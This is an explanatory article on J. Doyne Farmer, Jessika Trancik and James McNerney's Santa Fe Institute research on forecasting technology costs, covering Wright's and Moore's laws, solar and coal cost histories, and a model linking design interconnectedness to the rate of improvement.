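# J. Doyne Farmer's Technology Forecasting Research with Jessika Trancik and James McNerney at the Santa Fe Institute

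## What question did the Santa Fe group take up, and what is a performance curve?

Technology forecasting means estimating how cheap or how capable a technology will become. Governments and investors need such estimates when they choose between technologies that are still changing. For example, a kind of power plant that costs too much today may be the cheapest in twenty years. Between 2007 and 2012, a small group at the Santa Fe Institute, a private research centre in New Mexico that studies complex systems, asked whether a technology's past costs are a good guide to its future costs, and why some technologies get cheaper so much faster than others.

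The physicist J. Doyne Farmer worked on these questions with Jessika Trancik, a materials scientist, and James McNerney, then a doctoral student in physics. In 2007, Farmer and Trancik reviewed the evidence on energy costs in *Dynamics of technological development in the energy sector*. In 2011, all three and the physicist Sidney Redner published a mathematical model that relates a technology's rate of improvement to how its parts depend on one another.

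### The people and their posts

Farmer came to the subject from a career in prediction. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Doyne Farmer on Complexity and Predicting Technological Progress*, he recalls building a concealed computer with friends in the 1970s that predicted roughly where a roulette ball would land, giving them an edge of about 20% over the house. He later led a complex systems group at Los Alamos National Laboratory and co-founded Prediction Company, a firm that traded stocks by computer. Farmer (2023) dates his Santa Fe professorship from 1999 to 2012. From 2010 he was also a fellow at the Potsdam Institute, a German centre for climate research. Technology was something of a second subject for him in these years. In a curriculum vitae of February 2009, Farmer (2009) lists many papers on financial markets and only one on technology costs, the review with Trancik.

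Trancik earned her doctorate at Oxford and worked for the United Nations in Geneva and Columbia University's Earth Institute before coming to Santa Fe on a research fellowship. She joined the faculty of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2010, according to MIT's *Jessika Trancik named director of the Sociotechnical Systems Research Center*, so she had left Santa Fe before the 2011 paper appeared. McNerney was a graduate fellow at Santa Fe and Boston University. The Trancik Lab describes his physics thesis as dealing with the "price evolution of technologies". He later worked with Farmer at Oxford, then moved to MIT.

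In April 2012 the Santa Fe Institute (2012) announced that Farmer would move to Oxford to lead the complexity economics programme at a new centre. The centre was a joint venture between the university's Martin School and the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), which the financier George Soros had founded. INET Oxford's staff profiles, *Eric Beinhocker* and *J. Doyne Farmer*, list Beinhocker, a former McKinsey partner, as the centre's founder and executive director, and Farmer as director of the Complexity Economics programme.

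### Experts or track records

People who want to know what solar panels or reactors will cost usually ask experts. Farmer and Trancik saw two problems with this. Experts disagree, sometimes dramatically, so a minister or investor who knows less than any of them has to decide which one to believe. Each expert also tends to specialise in one technology, or one family of technologies, and to champion it. Years later, Farmer gave an example in an interview with Hear This Idea. He said that ten or fifteen years before the interview, many experts had backed nuclear power and dismissed solar cells as too expensive, although solar prices had been falling steeply while nuclear prices rose.

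The alternative is to set the arguments aside and extend the trend. Farmer compares this with the way forecasters predict sunspots. They take the counts that observers with telescopes have kept since the seventeenth century and project them forward with a simple statistical model, without modeling the inside of the sun. Anyone can do the same with a table of past prices, without having an opinion about the technology. But the table leaves out whatever has not yet affected prices, such as a physical limit that engineers can already see coming, so it is far from obvious that extending the trend should predict better than an expert.

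In 2007, Farmer and Trancik thought it was clear that extrapolations did better than random guesses, but they could not say how much better. Without knowing that, nobody can decide how much to rely on an extrapolation.

### Wright's law

The best-known trend of this kind comes from aircraft. Theodore Wright, a First World War flyer who had gone into the aviation business, published an article in 1936 on the cost of building aeroplanes in the United States. He found that each time cumulative production doubled (the total number of aeroplanes ever made, not the number made that year), the cost of making one dropped by about 20%. Wright's law is the general hypothesis that unit cost falls as a power of cumulative production:

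c = k n^(−α)

Here c is the cost of one unit, n is the cumulative number of units, and the constant k is the cost when n equals 1. The larger the exponent α, the faster the technology improves. Since few people have a feel for exponents, researchers usually quote the progress ratio, R = 2^(−α), which is the cost after cumulative production doubles divided by the cost before.

With a progress ratio of 80%, 2^(−α) = 0.8, so α is about 0.32. If the thousandth unit costs $100, the two-thousandth costs $80, the four-thousandth $64 and the eight-thousandth about $51. A tenfold rise in cumulative production multiplies the cost by 10^(−0.32), or roughly 0.48, so the ten-thousandth unit costs about $48. The next such cut requires another tenfold rise, to a hundred thousand units. Costs therefore fall more slowly as cumulative production increases, unless production keeps growing rapidly.

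Taking logarithms turns the formula into log c = log k − α log n, so a power law is a straight line with slope −α on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes. A forecaster can fit the line to past data and extend it. The price of the Ford Model T between 1909 and 1923 follows such a line fairly well.

Charts like this have several names. A "learning curve" or "progress function" typically describes a single firm or plant, and many of the early ones tracked only labour. An "experience curve", which the Boston Consulting Group developed in the 1960s, covers all the costs of making and marketing a product across an industry. Farmer and Trancik introduced "performance curve" as a general term that includes all of these, as well as charts of performance measures other than cost.

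Cumulative production stands in for accumulated know-how, which is presumed to make the next aeroplane cheaper but is much harder to measure. Counting aeroplanes can also mislead, because a small biplane and a large jet airliner each add one to the total. For energy, however, watts of generating capacity give a consistent measure over decades if, as Farmer and Trancik assume, a watt is equally useful at any date.

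### Moore's law

Another way to extrapolate is to put time on the horizontal axis. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the density of integrated circuits would keep doubling at a regular interval, which turned out to be roughly two years. The generalised form of Moore's law extends this idea to costs and to other technologies. It is the hypothesis that a technology's unit cost falls exponentially with time, at a rate specific to that technology:

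c(t) = c₀ e^(−bt)

Here c₀ is the initial cost and b is the technology's own rate of improvement. A cost that falls by 10% a year halves in a little under seven years. In his interview with Hear This Idea, Farmer says that computer chips improve by about 40% a year and solar cells by about 10%, but that most technologies show no such steady trend. In 2007 he and Trancik thought that trends over time were generally less consistent than trends with production, and that Moore's case was the notable exception.

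The two laws can be hard to tell apart. If production grows exponentially, with n proportional to e^(at), while cost falls as e^(−bt), then cost is also a power of cumulative production, with α = b/a, and the same data will fit both laws. Farmer and Trancik credit this observation to a 1979 paper by D. Sahal. The laws can still imply different policies. A government can make solar panels cheaper by getting more of them built if Wright's law describes cause and effect, but if cost simply falls with time, the government can wait for the price to drop.

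### Why the method was in doubt

In his slides for the institute's summer school, *Patterns of technological evolution*, Farmer (2008) asked, "How reliable are projections?" The literature of the time had no good answer.

Part of the difficulty was that progress ratios varied so much. In 1984 J. M. Dutton and A. Thomas had assembled 108 of them from 22 field studies, in industries that included papermaking, apparel, steel, aircraft and electronics. The ratios centred on Wright's 80%, but they ran from 55% to 108%. The formula shows how much that range matters:

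| Progress ratio | Exponent α | Cost after a tenfold rise in cumulative production |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.86 | 14% of the starting cost |
| 70% | 0.51 | 31% |
| 80% | 0.32 | 48% |
| 90% | 0.15 | 70% |
| 108% | −0.11 | 129% |

A ratio above 100% means that the product became more expensive as output accumulated. Modest differences in the assumed ratio lead to large differences in predicted cost over a long forecast. If two forecasters differ only in that one assumes 75% and the other 85%, the second will predict a cost about three and a half times as high after a thousandfold rise in production.

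Farmer and Trancik would not conclude from the spread that some technologies improve faster than others, because short, noisy records can produce different slopes by chance even where the underlying rate is the same. Separating chance from real difference requires a statistical model of what chance alone would produce, and the field did not have one. Many records also gave prices instead of costs, which mixes changes in profit margins into the trend.

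A curve that had fit well could also stop fitting. Ford's costs fell sharply just before the Model T, when the company decided to focus on cheap cars, and then followed a power law through the Model T years. Around 1925 buyers' tastes changed and Ford went back to larger, more comfortable cars, and its costs rose for almost four decades. A forecast that extended the Model T trend would have been badly wrong about the cost of later Fords, though perhaps not about how efficiently Ford could build them, since the car had changed.

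Researchers had written hundreds of papers on the subject, but none had systematically tested the forecasts across a large collection of technologies. A curve can fit old data well and still predict badly, so the fair test is hindcasting, in which the researcher hides the later part of a record, fits the curve to the earlier part, forecasts the hidden years and measures the error. In his 2008 slides, Farmer complained of a "lack of out-of-sample testing". So when he and Trancik wrote that the forecasts were "much better than random", they were giving an informed opinion without a measured error rate to support it.

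There was also no accepted theory of why cost should follow a power law, although several models could produce this relationship under particular assumptions. This was a practical problem as well as a scientific one, because a forecaster who does not know why a curve holds has little warning of when it will stop holding.

### The grant and the 2008 workshop

The US National Science Foundation funded the work through a grant called "Modeling the Dynamics of Technological Evolution". Farmer lists the grant as $380,655 for January 2008 to December 2010, about half the size of his grant from the same agency to study financial markets. NM EPSCoR, a New Mexico research-funding programme, lists it as $391,020, ending in December 2011, so the foundation seems to have added a little money and another year.

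In August 2008 the institute held a three-day workshop on the same subject. In their announcement, the Santa Fe Institute's *Modeling Technological Innovation*, the organisers promised to bring together economics, engineering, sociology, physics, biology and business, and to compare how each discipline views technological change. The programme, also titled *Modeling Technological Innovation* (2008), included speakers from several of these fields. The economist William Nordhaus of Yale had a session. The historian Joel Mokyr was to speak on the beginnings of modern economic growth, and Alessandro Nuvolari on British steam engineering between 1800 and 1850. Chris Magee of MIT was to report progress towards a "more useful theory" of engineering innovation, and Doug Erwin of the Smithsonian Institution was to speak on patterns of innovation in biology.

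Farmer and Trancik's review relied on work by several of the speakers. Nebojsa Nakicenovic and Alan McDonald had each co-written one of the three publications that the review singled out as the best existing attempts to measure how useful performance curves are for forecasting. Gregory Nemet had compiled much of the cost data on solar power, and W. Brian Arthur had developed the idea that complex technologies are combinations of simpler ones. McDonald, who worked at the International Atomic Energy Agency, called his talk "Nuclear Power + Learning Curves = Frustration(squared)". Nuclear power fitted Wright's law worst of all the technologies in the 2007 review.

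## What did Farmer and Trancik conclude about energy costs in 2007?

Farmer and Trancik wrote their review for investors. It appeared in December 2007 as a chapter of the London Accord. Long Finance's *London Accord 2007* (2007) describes the Accord as an "open source" collection of research on investment and climate change. Banks supplied many of the chapters, including JPMorgan Chase's on carbon capture and Morgan Stanley's on emissions trading. The sponsors included BP and the City of London Corporation. Onstwedder and Mainelli, in *The London Accord*, put the total effort at about £7 million.

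Farmer and Trancik estimated that making solar power competitive would take roughly $200 billion if past trends continued, but small differences in the assumed trend changed the estimate enormously.

### Solar, wind and nuclear power

The review compares how the capital costs of five energy technologies changed as total installed capacity grew. Most of these costs are the price of building one watt of peak generating capacity. The nuclear and pollution-control data cover the United States, and the rest are global.

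| Technology | Years | Progress ratio | Trend in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photovoltaics (solar panels) | 1975–2003 | 0.77 | Fairly steady fall |
| Wind | 1981–2001 | 0.87 | Fairly steady fall |
| Solar thermal electricity | 1985–1991 | None given | Too little data to show a clear trend |
| Nitrogen oxide controls on gas plants | 1974–2003 | None given | Noisy, tending downwards |
| Nuclear power | 1970–1996 | None given | Rose almost tenfold |

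Only photovoltaics and wind fitted Wright's law reasonably well. Their progress ratios mean that a tenfold rise in capacity cut the cost of solar by about 58% and wind by about 37%. The cost per watt of American nuclear power rose as utilities added capacity.

Farmer and Trancik argued that costs follow the curve only while producers are mainly trying to reduce cost. In their view, the Model T trend broke because Ford stopped putting low cost first. Reactor builders faced a similar change when regulators tightened the safety rules. Farmer and Trancik thought this was the main reason nuclear costs rose, but they were not certain. European reactors reportedly did not show the same increase, which would suggest a cause specific to the United States, but reliable European figures were hard to get.

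This explanation is plausible, but much easier to apply after a curve has failed than before. Most products have to meet some requirement besides price, and a forecaster needs to know in advance which new requirement will break the trend. Farmer and Trancik did make one such prediction. They expected fossil fuel technologies to become more expensive if governments penalised carbon emissions, because their builders would have a new goal, while low-carbon technologies would be relatively unaffected.

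The size of the unit may also matter. In a 2006 paper, Trancik suggested that technologies built in small units should improve faster, because a given research budget pays for more rounds of trial and improvement. A developer can test a new solar cell far more cheaply than a new reactor. Unit size would also explain why solar improved and nuclear did not, but one country's record of reactor costs is not enough to separate the effect of unit size from that of safety rules.

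### How much would it cost to make solar competitive?

American retail electricity prices had stayed around 10 cents per kilowatt-hour for forty years, while the cost of solar electricity had fallen more than a hundredfold. Farmer and Trancik assumed that solar would match the 10-cent rate at a price of $1 per watt. They extended the solar curve to that price and added up the cost of all the capacity people would have to buy before solar reached it.

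They do not state where the curve starts. However, a start at about 1 GW of cumulative capacity (a gigawatt is a billion watts) and $5 per watt reproduces all of their figures, so this is almost certainly what lies behind them. With n in gigawatts, the cost per watt is then

c = 5 n^(−α)

and it reaches $1 when n = N = 5^(1/α). The total spending, in billions of dollars, is the area under the curve from 1 to N:

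S = ∫₁ᴺ 5 n^(−α) dn = [5/(1 − α)] × (N^(1−α) − 1)

At a progress ratio of 80%, α is 0.322, so N is about 148 GW and S is about $211 billion. The first three columns below come from the review, in 2000 dollars. The last column is calculated from the inferred start.

| Progress ratio | Capacity needed to reach $1 per watt | Total spending | Part of spending above $1 per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 23 GW | $37 billion | $15 billion |
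| 75% | 48 GW | $74 billion | $27 billion |
| 80% | 148 GW | $211 billion | $64 billion |
| 85% | 957 GW | $1.24 trillion | $290 billion |
| 90% | 39,700 GW | $46.8 trillion | $7.1 trillion |

The last column matters because the buyers get solar panels for their money. At 80% they buy 147 GW of capacity, which would have cost $147 billion at the competitive price of $1 per watt. The extra cost of starting early is therefore $211 billion minus $147 billion, or about $64 billion. Van der Zwaan and Rabl drew the same distinction in *The learning potential of photovoltaics* (2004), which the review cites for its table. They thought the health and environmental damage from fossil fuels could justify a considerable share of the extra cost, though probably not all of it.

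In the table, raising the ratio from 70% to 90% multiplies the total cost by more than a thousand, and the historical data did not show which ratio to use. One survey of past solar prices gave a ratio of 0.74 and another gave 0.83, and the difference between them changed the required investment by more than a factor of ten. Farmer and Trancik averaged the two surveys to get their ratio of 0.77.

The calculation also assumes that building more panels would bring down their cost, even in a crash programme. Farmer and Trancik point out that aircraft production in the Second World War had followed Wright's law at roughly the earlier rates. But they also report that Gregory Nemet had traced the fall in solar module costs mainly to larger factories, more efficient panels and cheaper silicon, rather than to workers and engineers learning by repetition.

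The curve could still hold in that case, because economies of scale can also produce a power law. If a factory costs the same to run whatever number of units, n, it makes, the cost per unit is K/n, where K is the fixed cost. This is Wright's law with α = 1 and a progress ratio of 50%. A government that bought more panels would still lower their price by making larger factories worthwhile. It would have less influence over any part of the fall in price that came from cheaper silicon or laboratory research.

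### What happened to solar prices

Module prices fell below $1 per watt around the end of 2011 (somewhat earlier in the table's year-2000 dollars), when the world had installed roughly 70 GW. This result lies between the table's 75% and 80% rows. A curve from 1 GW at $5 to 70 GW at $1 has a progress ratio of about 77%, the same as the one fitted to the 1975–2003 data. The extrapolation therefore did well, although prices departed far from the trend between 2003 and 2012. The industry's annual technology roadmap, ITRPV (2026), attributes these departures to market fluctuations.

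These prices are for modules, the panels themselves, and exclude the inverter, mounting and labour that a working system also needs. The 2007 target makes most sense as a module price too, because $5 per watt was far too low for a complete system when the world had only 1 GW installed. A module price also fits the target of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If panels average 15% of their rated output and the owner repays a loan at 5% over 30 years, a system costing $2 per watt produces electricity at about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which leaves $1 per watt for everything besides the module. Large complete systems reached $1 per watt only around 2019, with roughly 600 GW installed.

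Module prices then fell much further. According to ITRPV, manufacturers had shipped a total of 3,178 GW by the end of 2025, and the average price was $0.09 per watt, or about 5 cents in 2000 dollars. At that level of production, the 80% curve gives 37 cents and even the 70% curve gives about 8 cents.

Some of this is due to a glut. ITRPV estimates that the world's module factories can make about 1,460 GW a year, roughly double the year's shipments, and lists overcapacity as one cause of the steep price drop in 2024. The price has since risen a little. Shanghai Metals Market's *Costs Rise, Buyers Resist* (2026) reports $0.1075 per watt on 30 September 2026 for a standard module at a Chinese port, before shipping and import duties.

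Solar is a single case, and it was already one of the two technologies in the review with a regular record. Its success does not show how often such forecasts succeed.

### Better technology against scarcer fuel

The 2007 cost comparison omitted coal and gas, partly because the price of a power plant doesn't include fuel. Farmer and Trancik expected fuel to make the cost of fossil electricity follow a different pattern. Better power plants, mining and drilling lower the cost, but companies extract the easiest deposits first, which raises it as the remaining fuel becomes harder to reach. They thought this scarcity might already be raising the price of natural gas and would affect coal later. Sunlight and wind are free, so solar and wind power have no comparable pressure raising their costs, apart from occasional shortages of materials such as silicon.

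McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, followed this up with American data from 1882, when the first coal-fired power plant opened, to 2006. They worked with averages across plants, adjusted for inflation, and built up the cost of a kilowatt-hour from its physical parts:

total cost = operation and maintenance + (coal price + transport) / (energy density × efficiency) + (construction cost × CRF) / (capacity factor × 8,760)

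The second term is the cost of fuel. It depends on how much energy a ton of coal holds and on how much of that energy the plant turns into electricity. The third term spreads the cost of building a kilowatt of capacity over the electricity that it produces. The capacity factor is the plant's actual output as a share of its maximum, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. CRF, the capital recovery factor, is the yearly repayment on each dollar borrowed:

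CRF = r(1 + r)^n / [(1 + r)^n − 1]

Here r is the interest rate and n is the length of the loan, which the authors set at 30 years. They then worked out how much each variable had contributed to the change in total cost, in cents per kilowatt-hour:

| Source of change | 1902–1970 | 1970–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal efficiency | −15.0 | +0.0 |
| Capacity factor | −7.0 | −0.1 |
| Construction cost | −3.4 | +1.5 |
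| Operation and maintenance | −2.9 | +0.2 |
| Coal price | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Transport, energy density and interest rate | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Total | −27.2 | +1.8 |

Coal power became 90% cheaper between 1902 and 1970, and more than half of the drop came from improved efficiency. The earliest plants turned less than 3% of the coal's energy into electricity. By the 1960s the average was about a third, and it has hardly changed since. After 1970, electricity from new coal plants became 57% more expensive, almost entirely because construction costs doubled by 1987 and did not come back down. Some inputs are estimates. For instance, the researchers filled gaps in the maintenance record by assuming that maintenance cost 21% as much as fuel, the share in the years with data. But their total tracks the average price of American electricity fairly well.

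The reversal in construction costs helps test the argument about Ford and nuclear safety. It began around 1970, when the Clean Air Act and later laws required plants to control their pollution. The timing fits, but the equipment added too little to explain a doubling of costs. An earlier study by the economists Paul Joskow and Nancy Rose, cited by McNerney and colleagues, found that sulphur scrubbers added about 15% to the cost of a plant and cooling towers about 6%. Pollution controls may also have raised costs indirectly by making plants more complicated and slower to build. Plants also became smaller after 1970, and builders became less productive. Joskow and Rose still could not account for much of the increase, so new requirements are at best part of the explanation.

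### Commodities and technologies

The price of coal showed no long-term trend over 125 years. McNerney and colleagues suggested that this is because coal is mainly a commodity, a raw material that people trade. If everyone could see that coal would be much more expensive in ten years, speculators would buy it now and store it, which would raise today's price and remove the predictable gain. A pure technology, in their terms, is a body of knowledge, and its cost can fall predictably for decades as the knowledge grows. Real products lie between the two. A solar panel contains metals and silicon, but the cost of silicon is mostly the cost of processing it, so they thought that panels probably behave more like a technology.

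They tested the idea on the coal price with a simple statistical model:

p_t = φ p_(t−1) + μ + ε_t

Here p_t is the logarithm of the price in year t, μ is a constant and ε_t is a random shock. If φ equals 1, the price follows a random walk, in which every shock is permanent. If φ is less than 1, the price drifts back towards a normal level. The estimate of φ was 0.956 ± 0.053, and further tests could not rule out a random walk.

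McNerney and colleagues overstate the evidence when they treat this as confirmation, because the data also fit a price that slowly returns to normal, closing half of any gap in about fifteen years. The difference matters for long forecasts, because uncertainty keeps growing if the price follows a random walk but levels off if the price returns to normal. On either reading, there is no sign of the steady decline seen in solar.

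Farmer and Trancik conclude that coal prices set a "fluctuating floor" under the cost of coal power. Between 1968 and 1978, the rise in coal prices alone increased the cost of coal-fired electricity by 64%. Even if construction costs started falling again, fuel would make up a growing share of the total cost, which would end up following the price of coal. Better efficiency could not help much. Raising it from 33% to 43% would cut fuel costs by 23%, whereas the early industry had cut them by a factor of ten.

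Farmer and Trancik acknowledge that the argument from speculation rules out only large changes that traders can foresee. It doesn't rule out surprises or changes too slow to be worth betting on. Coal mining also improves like a technology while the deposits get worse. Farmer and Trancik found it "a bit interesting" that these two effects had stayed so evenly balanced for 130 years, and they had no explanation for it.

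### One technology or several?

If some technologies become cheaper as people buy them, a government has to decide how to divide its money among technologies. Farmer and Trancik compare this decision with choosing a financial portfolio. An investor can rarely predict which shares will do best, and buying a share does not improve the company's business, so holding many makes sense. Buying solar panels, however, makes later panels cheaper, which is a reason to concentrate spending on one technology.

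Suppose two technologies each have 1 GW installed, cost $1 per watt and have a progress ratio of 80%, and a government will buy 14 GW in total. If it splits the order equally, each technology reaches 8 GW and costs 51 cents per watt. Buying only one is better, because that technology reaches 15 GW and its cost falls to 42 cents per watt.

Now suppose one of the technologies has a ratio of 80% and the other 95%, and nobody knows which is which. A government that backs only one ends up with a cost of either 42 or 82 cents, an average of 62. If it splits the order, it is sure to have one technology at 51 cents, and it learns which one to buy next. Diversifying is better here, even though half of the order goes to the worse technology.

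Farmer and Trancik warn that a government that spreads its money across too many technologies may find that none improves much. If it concentrates its spending too early, it may become locked in to a poor choice, because the favoured technology keeps getting cheaper while a better rival gets too few orders to do the same. Investors who care mostly about the near future make lock-in more likely, since they prefer whatever is cheapest today. Private firms also tend to spend too little on research, because competitors share the benefits. Farmer and Trancik see public research as a way to pursue longer-range goals, and quotas for renewable power as a way to set part of the portfolio in advance.

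The best way to split investment among technologies depends on how much their progress ratios differ, how well past ratios predict future ones, and whether related technologies succeed or fail together. Nobody had good estimates of these in 2007. The mathematics was also harder than in finance, because the investments change the costs. Farmer and Trancik wrote that nobody understood the right balance "even at a qualitative level". Farmer later returned to the problem with Rupert Way at INET Oxford.

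## Why should a more interconnected design improve more slowly?

A government dividing its money among technologies needs to know how fast each one will improve, but a young technology's record is too short to fit a curve to. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2011) suggested that forecasters could use the technology's design instead. In their model, engineers improve a technology by trial and error, and changing one part also changes the cost of other parts. The more parts each change affects, the more slowly the total cost falls.

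The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in May 2011. The abstract of the group's 2009 preprint states the same results in nearly the same words.

### Earlier models of random search

The economist John Muth had already explained Wright's law for a technology with a single component in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (1986). He complained that existing theories either failed to account for the main facts or assumed what they were supposed to explain. He supposed instead that manufacturers search at random within a fixed population of possible methods. Cheaper methods become harder to find as the cost falls, and under certain conditions this produces a power law. Muth's theory is also consistent with costs that fall slowly at first, then irregularly, and eventually stop falling.

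Most products have many parts that must work together. In *The Production Recipes Approach to Modeling Technological Innovation*, Auerswald and colleagues (2000) described production as a recipe, a complete account of the engineering process, and let its components affect one another's costs. With suitably chosen parameters, their simulations of learning on a shop floor produced curves that matched real ones. However, the simulations gave no formula for the curves' exponent, so what sets the rate of improvement remained unclear.

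McNerney and colleagues fixed four of the recipe model's six parameters, which made the model simple enough to solve on paper. They assumed an endless production run, one attempted change per unit produced, unlimited alternatives for every component, and a single starting component for each attempt.

### How an innovation attempt works

The model divides a technology into n components, which can be physical parts or steps in a process. One example in the preprint is the step "move a box across a room", which a factory might first do with a forklift and later with a conveyor belt. The technology's cost is the sum of its components' costs.

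A design structure matrix records which components affect which. Each column stands for one component, and the marks in it show which components' costs would change if engineers changed that component. Every component affects its own cost. The preprint includes a real matrix for a car's brake system, with 13 components.

Each attempt to improve the technology has four steps:

1. Pick a component at random.
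2. Use the matrix to find all the components it affects, including itself.
3. Draw a new cost at random for each of them.
4. Add up the new costs. If the total is lower than the old total for the same components, keep all the new costs. Otherwise, keep all the old ones.

Engineers therefore cannot keep the good draws and reject the bad ones. If a new brake disc saves $10 but needs a caliper that costs $15 more, they reject both. If the disc saves $15 and the caliper costs $10 more, they accept both.

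### One component

Suppose a technology has only one component, and a new version is equally likely to cost anything between 0 and 1. If the current cost is c, the chance of drawing a lower cost is also c. A successful draw averages c/2, so it saves c/2. Multiplying the chance of success by the average saving gives the expected change per attempt, where t is the number of attempts:

dc/dt ≈ −c × c/2 = −c²/2

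With an initial cost of 1, the solution is c = 2/(t + 2), which eventually falls in proportion to 1/t. If attempts stand in for production, this is Wright's law with α = 1. On average, each success halves both the cost and the chance that the next attempt will succeed. Engineers need about ten attempts to find an improvement at a cost of 0.1, and about twenty at 0.05.

The exact average cost is 1/(1 + t), so this shortcut gives the right exponent but a cost up to twice the true value. It overestimates the cost because it treats every run as having the average cost, while unlucky runs with high costs improve disproportionately fast.

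The model assumes that engineers search blindly. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better by using science and experience with past designs. They suggest that a more realistic version could make each attempt a modification of the current design, which they say might alter the predictions.

The power law appears because success becomes rarer as the design gets better. If every attempt had the same chance of cutting the current cost by 1%, the cost would instead fall exponentially with the number of attempts, and improvement would never slow down in percentage terms. It seems realistic that success becomes rarer in most mature technologies, but random search is only one possible reason for it.

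The model also assumes that costs can get arbitrarily close to zero. If a component contains $5 of copper that nobody can replace, only the cost above $5 can follow the power law, and the total cost will level off.

### Several components at once

Now suppose that each component affects d components, including itself. An attempt succeeds only if the d new costs have a low total, so nearly all of them must be low at the same time. This gets much harder as the technology improves.

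The table shows how much harder it is to improve a more interconnected design. It uses the preprint's formula for the chance of success, assuming each new cost is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range. The first two columns of odds assume that every component's cost has already dropped to 10% and 5% of its maximum, respectively.

| Connectivity d | Chance of success at 10% | Chance of success at 5% | Increase in total attempts needed to halve the cost | Progress ratio |
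|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 | 2 times | 50% |
| 2 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 200 | 4 times | 71% |
| 3 | 1 in 222 | 1 in 1,778 | 8 times | 79% |
| 4 | 1 in 938 | 1 in 15,000 | 16 times | 84% |

For example, if a design with d = 3 has reached some cost after a million attempts, reaching half that cost will take about eight million in total. With d = 4 it will take sixteen million.

The general formula also includes the component difficulty, γ, which describes how rare cheap versions of a component are. When c is small, the chance of drawing a cost below c is proportional to c^γ. A draw has a 1% chance of landing in the cheapest 1% of the range if γ is 1, and roughly a 0.01% chance if γ is 2.

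For d components to be cheap together, the chance is proportional to c^γ multiplied by itself d times, or c^(γd). The average saving from a success is proportional to c, as before. Multiplying the two gives

dc/dt ≈ −K c^(γd+1)

where K is a constant that depends on n, d and γ. The solution is

c(t) = c(0) × (1 + t/t₀)^(−1/(γd))

The cost barely changes until the number of attempts approaches t₀, and then it falls as a power law with exponent

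α = 1/(γd)

McNerney and colleagues checked this against simulations with 10 and 30 components and with d equal to 1 and 4. The long-run slopes agreed, but the formula put the cost somewhat too high and, for large d, underestimated how pronounced the slow start was.

The number of components does not appear in the exponent. A design with more components has a longer slow start, because engineers have more places to look and each success affects a smaller share of the total. After that, a machine with a thousand parts improves as fast as one with ten if the connectivity and component difficulty are the same. Complexity works differently in the economic model of *Innovation Complexity Tradeoff* (2025), where a firm must implement every element of a new idea properly, so each is a potential bottleneck.

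### The trouble with measuring difficulty

Wright's progress ratio of 80% corresponds to γd of about 3. That could mean a connectivity d of 3 and a difficulty γ of 1, or the reverse. The preprint describes γ as "problematic to measure independently", because it depends on how hard the problem is and on how good the inventors are. The preprint proposes studying many technologies and assuming either that γ is constant or that its differences average out.

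Trancik told MIT News in 2011 that the method was most useful for comparing technologies with similar components but different design complexity, such as rival designs for solar cells. This makes sense, since similar components are likely to have similar values of γ.

Comparing designs by connectivity alone also requires matrices with the same level of detail. Engineers can draw a matrix of whole systems, such as a car's fuel and electrical systems, or of individual parts. McNerney and colleagues note that the two will generally give different values of design complexity. Suppose three parts all affect one another, each with γ = 1. A matrix of parts gives d = 3. If the engineers treat the three parts as one component, d is 1, but the chance that its total cost falls below c is proportional to c³, so γ is 3. The product γd is 3 either way, so the predicted exponent is the same.

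### Bottlenecks

In real designs, some components affect many others and some affect few. To find the long-run rate of improvement in that case, McNerney and colleagues look for the easiest way to improve each component. Engineers can improve a component by changing it directly or by changing any other component that affects it. The easiest route is the one that involves the fewest components. In the long run, the component whose easiest route is hardest holds back the whole technology:

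d* = max over i of (min over j of d_j)

Here j runs over all the components that affect component i, including i itself, and d_j is the connectivity of j. The design complexity d* replaces d in the formula for the exponent, so α = 1/(γd*). This formula gave the right average rate in every case McNerney and colleagues studied, but they did not prove it for every possible matrix.

Take a design with three components:

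| Component | Components it affects | Components that affect it | Smallest connectivity among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A, B, C | 1 |
| B | A, B | B, C | 2 |
| C | A, B, C | C | 3 |

The largest number in the last column is 3, so d* = 3. Engineers can improve A by itself, but they can improve C only by drawing good costs for all three components at once. If they redesign C so that it no longer affects A, d* drops to 2. With γ = 1, the progress ratio improves from 79% to 71%.

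Cutting the link from B to A instead would not speed up improvement in the long run, because changing C would still affect all three components. Adding a link can even speed it up. If changing A also affected C, engineers could improve C by changing A, which would involve only two components, and d* would again be 2. So the claim that more interconnected designs improve more slowly is strictly true only when all components have the same connectivity.

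Koen Frenken, an innovation economist then at Eindhoven University of Technology, told MIT News that firms and governments should spend research money on simplifying existing technologies as well as inventing new ones. If the model is right, they should first find out which component is the bottleneck, since simplifying the others would not change the long-run rate of improvement.

Frenken's advice also involves changing the design structure matrix, which the model keeps fixed. Engineers often change it, for instance by merging two parts into one. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a process that generates new matrices. They also predict that a technology should improve faster after a redesign that lowers d*. Researchers could test this with matrices from different periods of one technology's history.

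### Long pauses and sudden drops

Bottlenecks can also make progress erratic. In the three-component example, A and B soon become cheap and C accounts for almost all of the cost. Engineers keep picking C, but their attempts nearly always fail. When one succeeds, the three new costs average a quarter of the old total each, so the total drops by about a quarter at once. Engineers then quickly make A and B cheap again, which leaves roughly a quarter of the old total. The wait for another success with C is then much longer, because the chance of success depends on the cube of the cost and is now about 64 times smaller.

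If several components are tied for slowest, their pauses and drops come at different times and partly cancel out. McNerney and colleagues simulated three seven-component designs 50,000 times each. In one design, four components were tied for slowest, and the cost fell fairly smoothly. In another, a single component was slowest, and the cost fell in irregular steps. Runs of that design also differed widely, purely by chance.

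If a real technology has a single bottleneck, a forecaster can learn little from a few years of data. A plateau might mean the technology has reached its limit, or only that the next improvement has not yet come.

### Testing the model with patents

The direct test would compute d* from the design structure matrices of many technologies and compare it with each technology's historical exponent. Nobody records how many attempts engineers have made, so the test would also need a proxy, usually cumulative production. McNerney and colleagues mention investment, installed capacity, research spending and time as alternatives.

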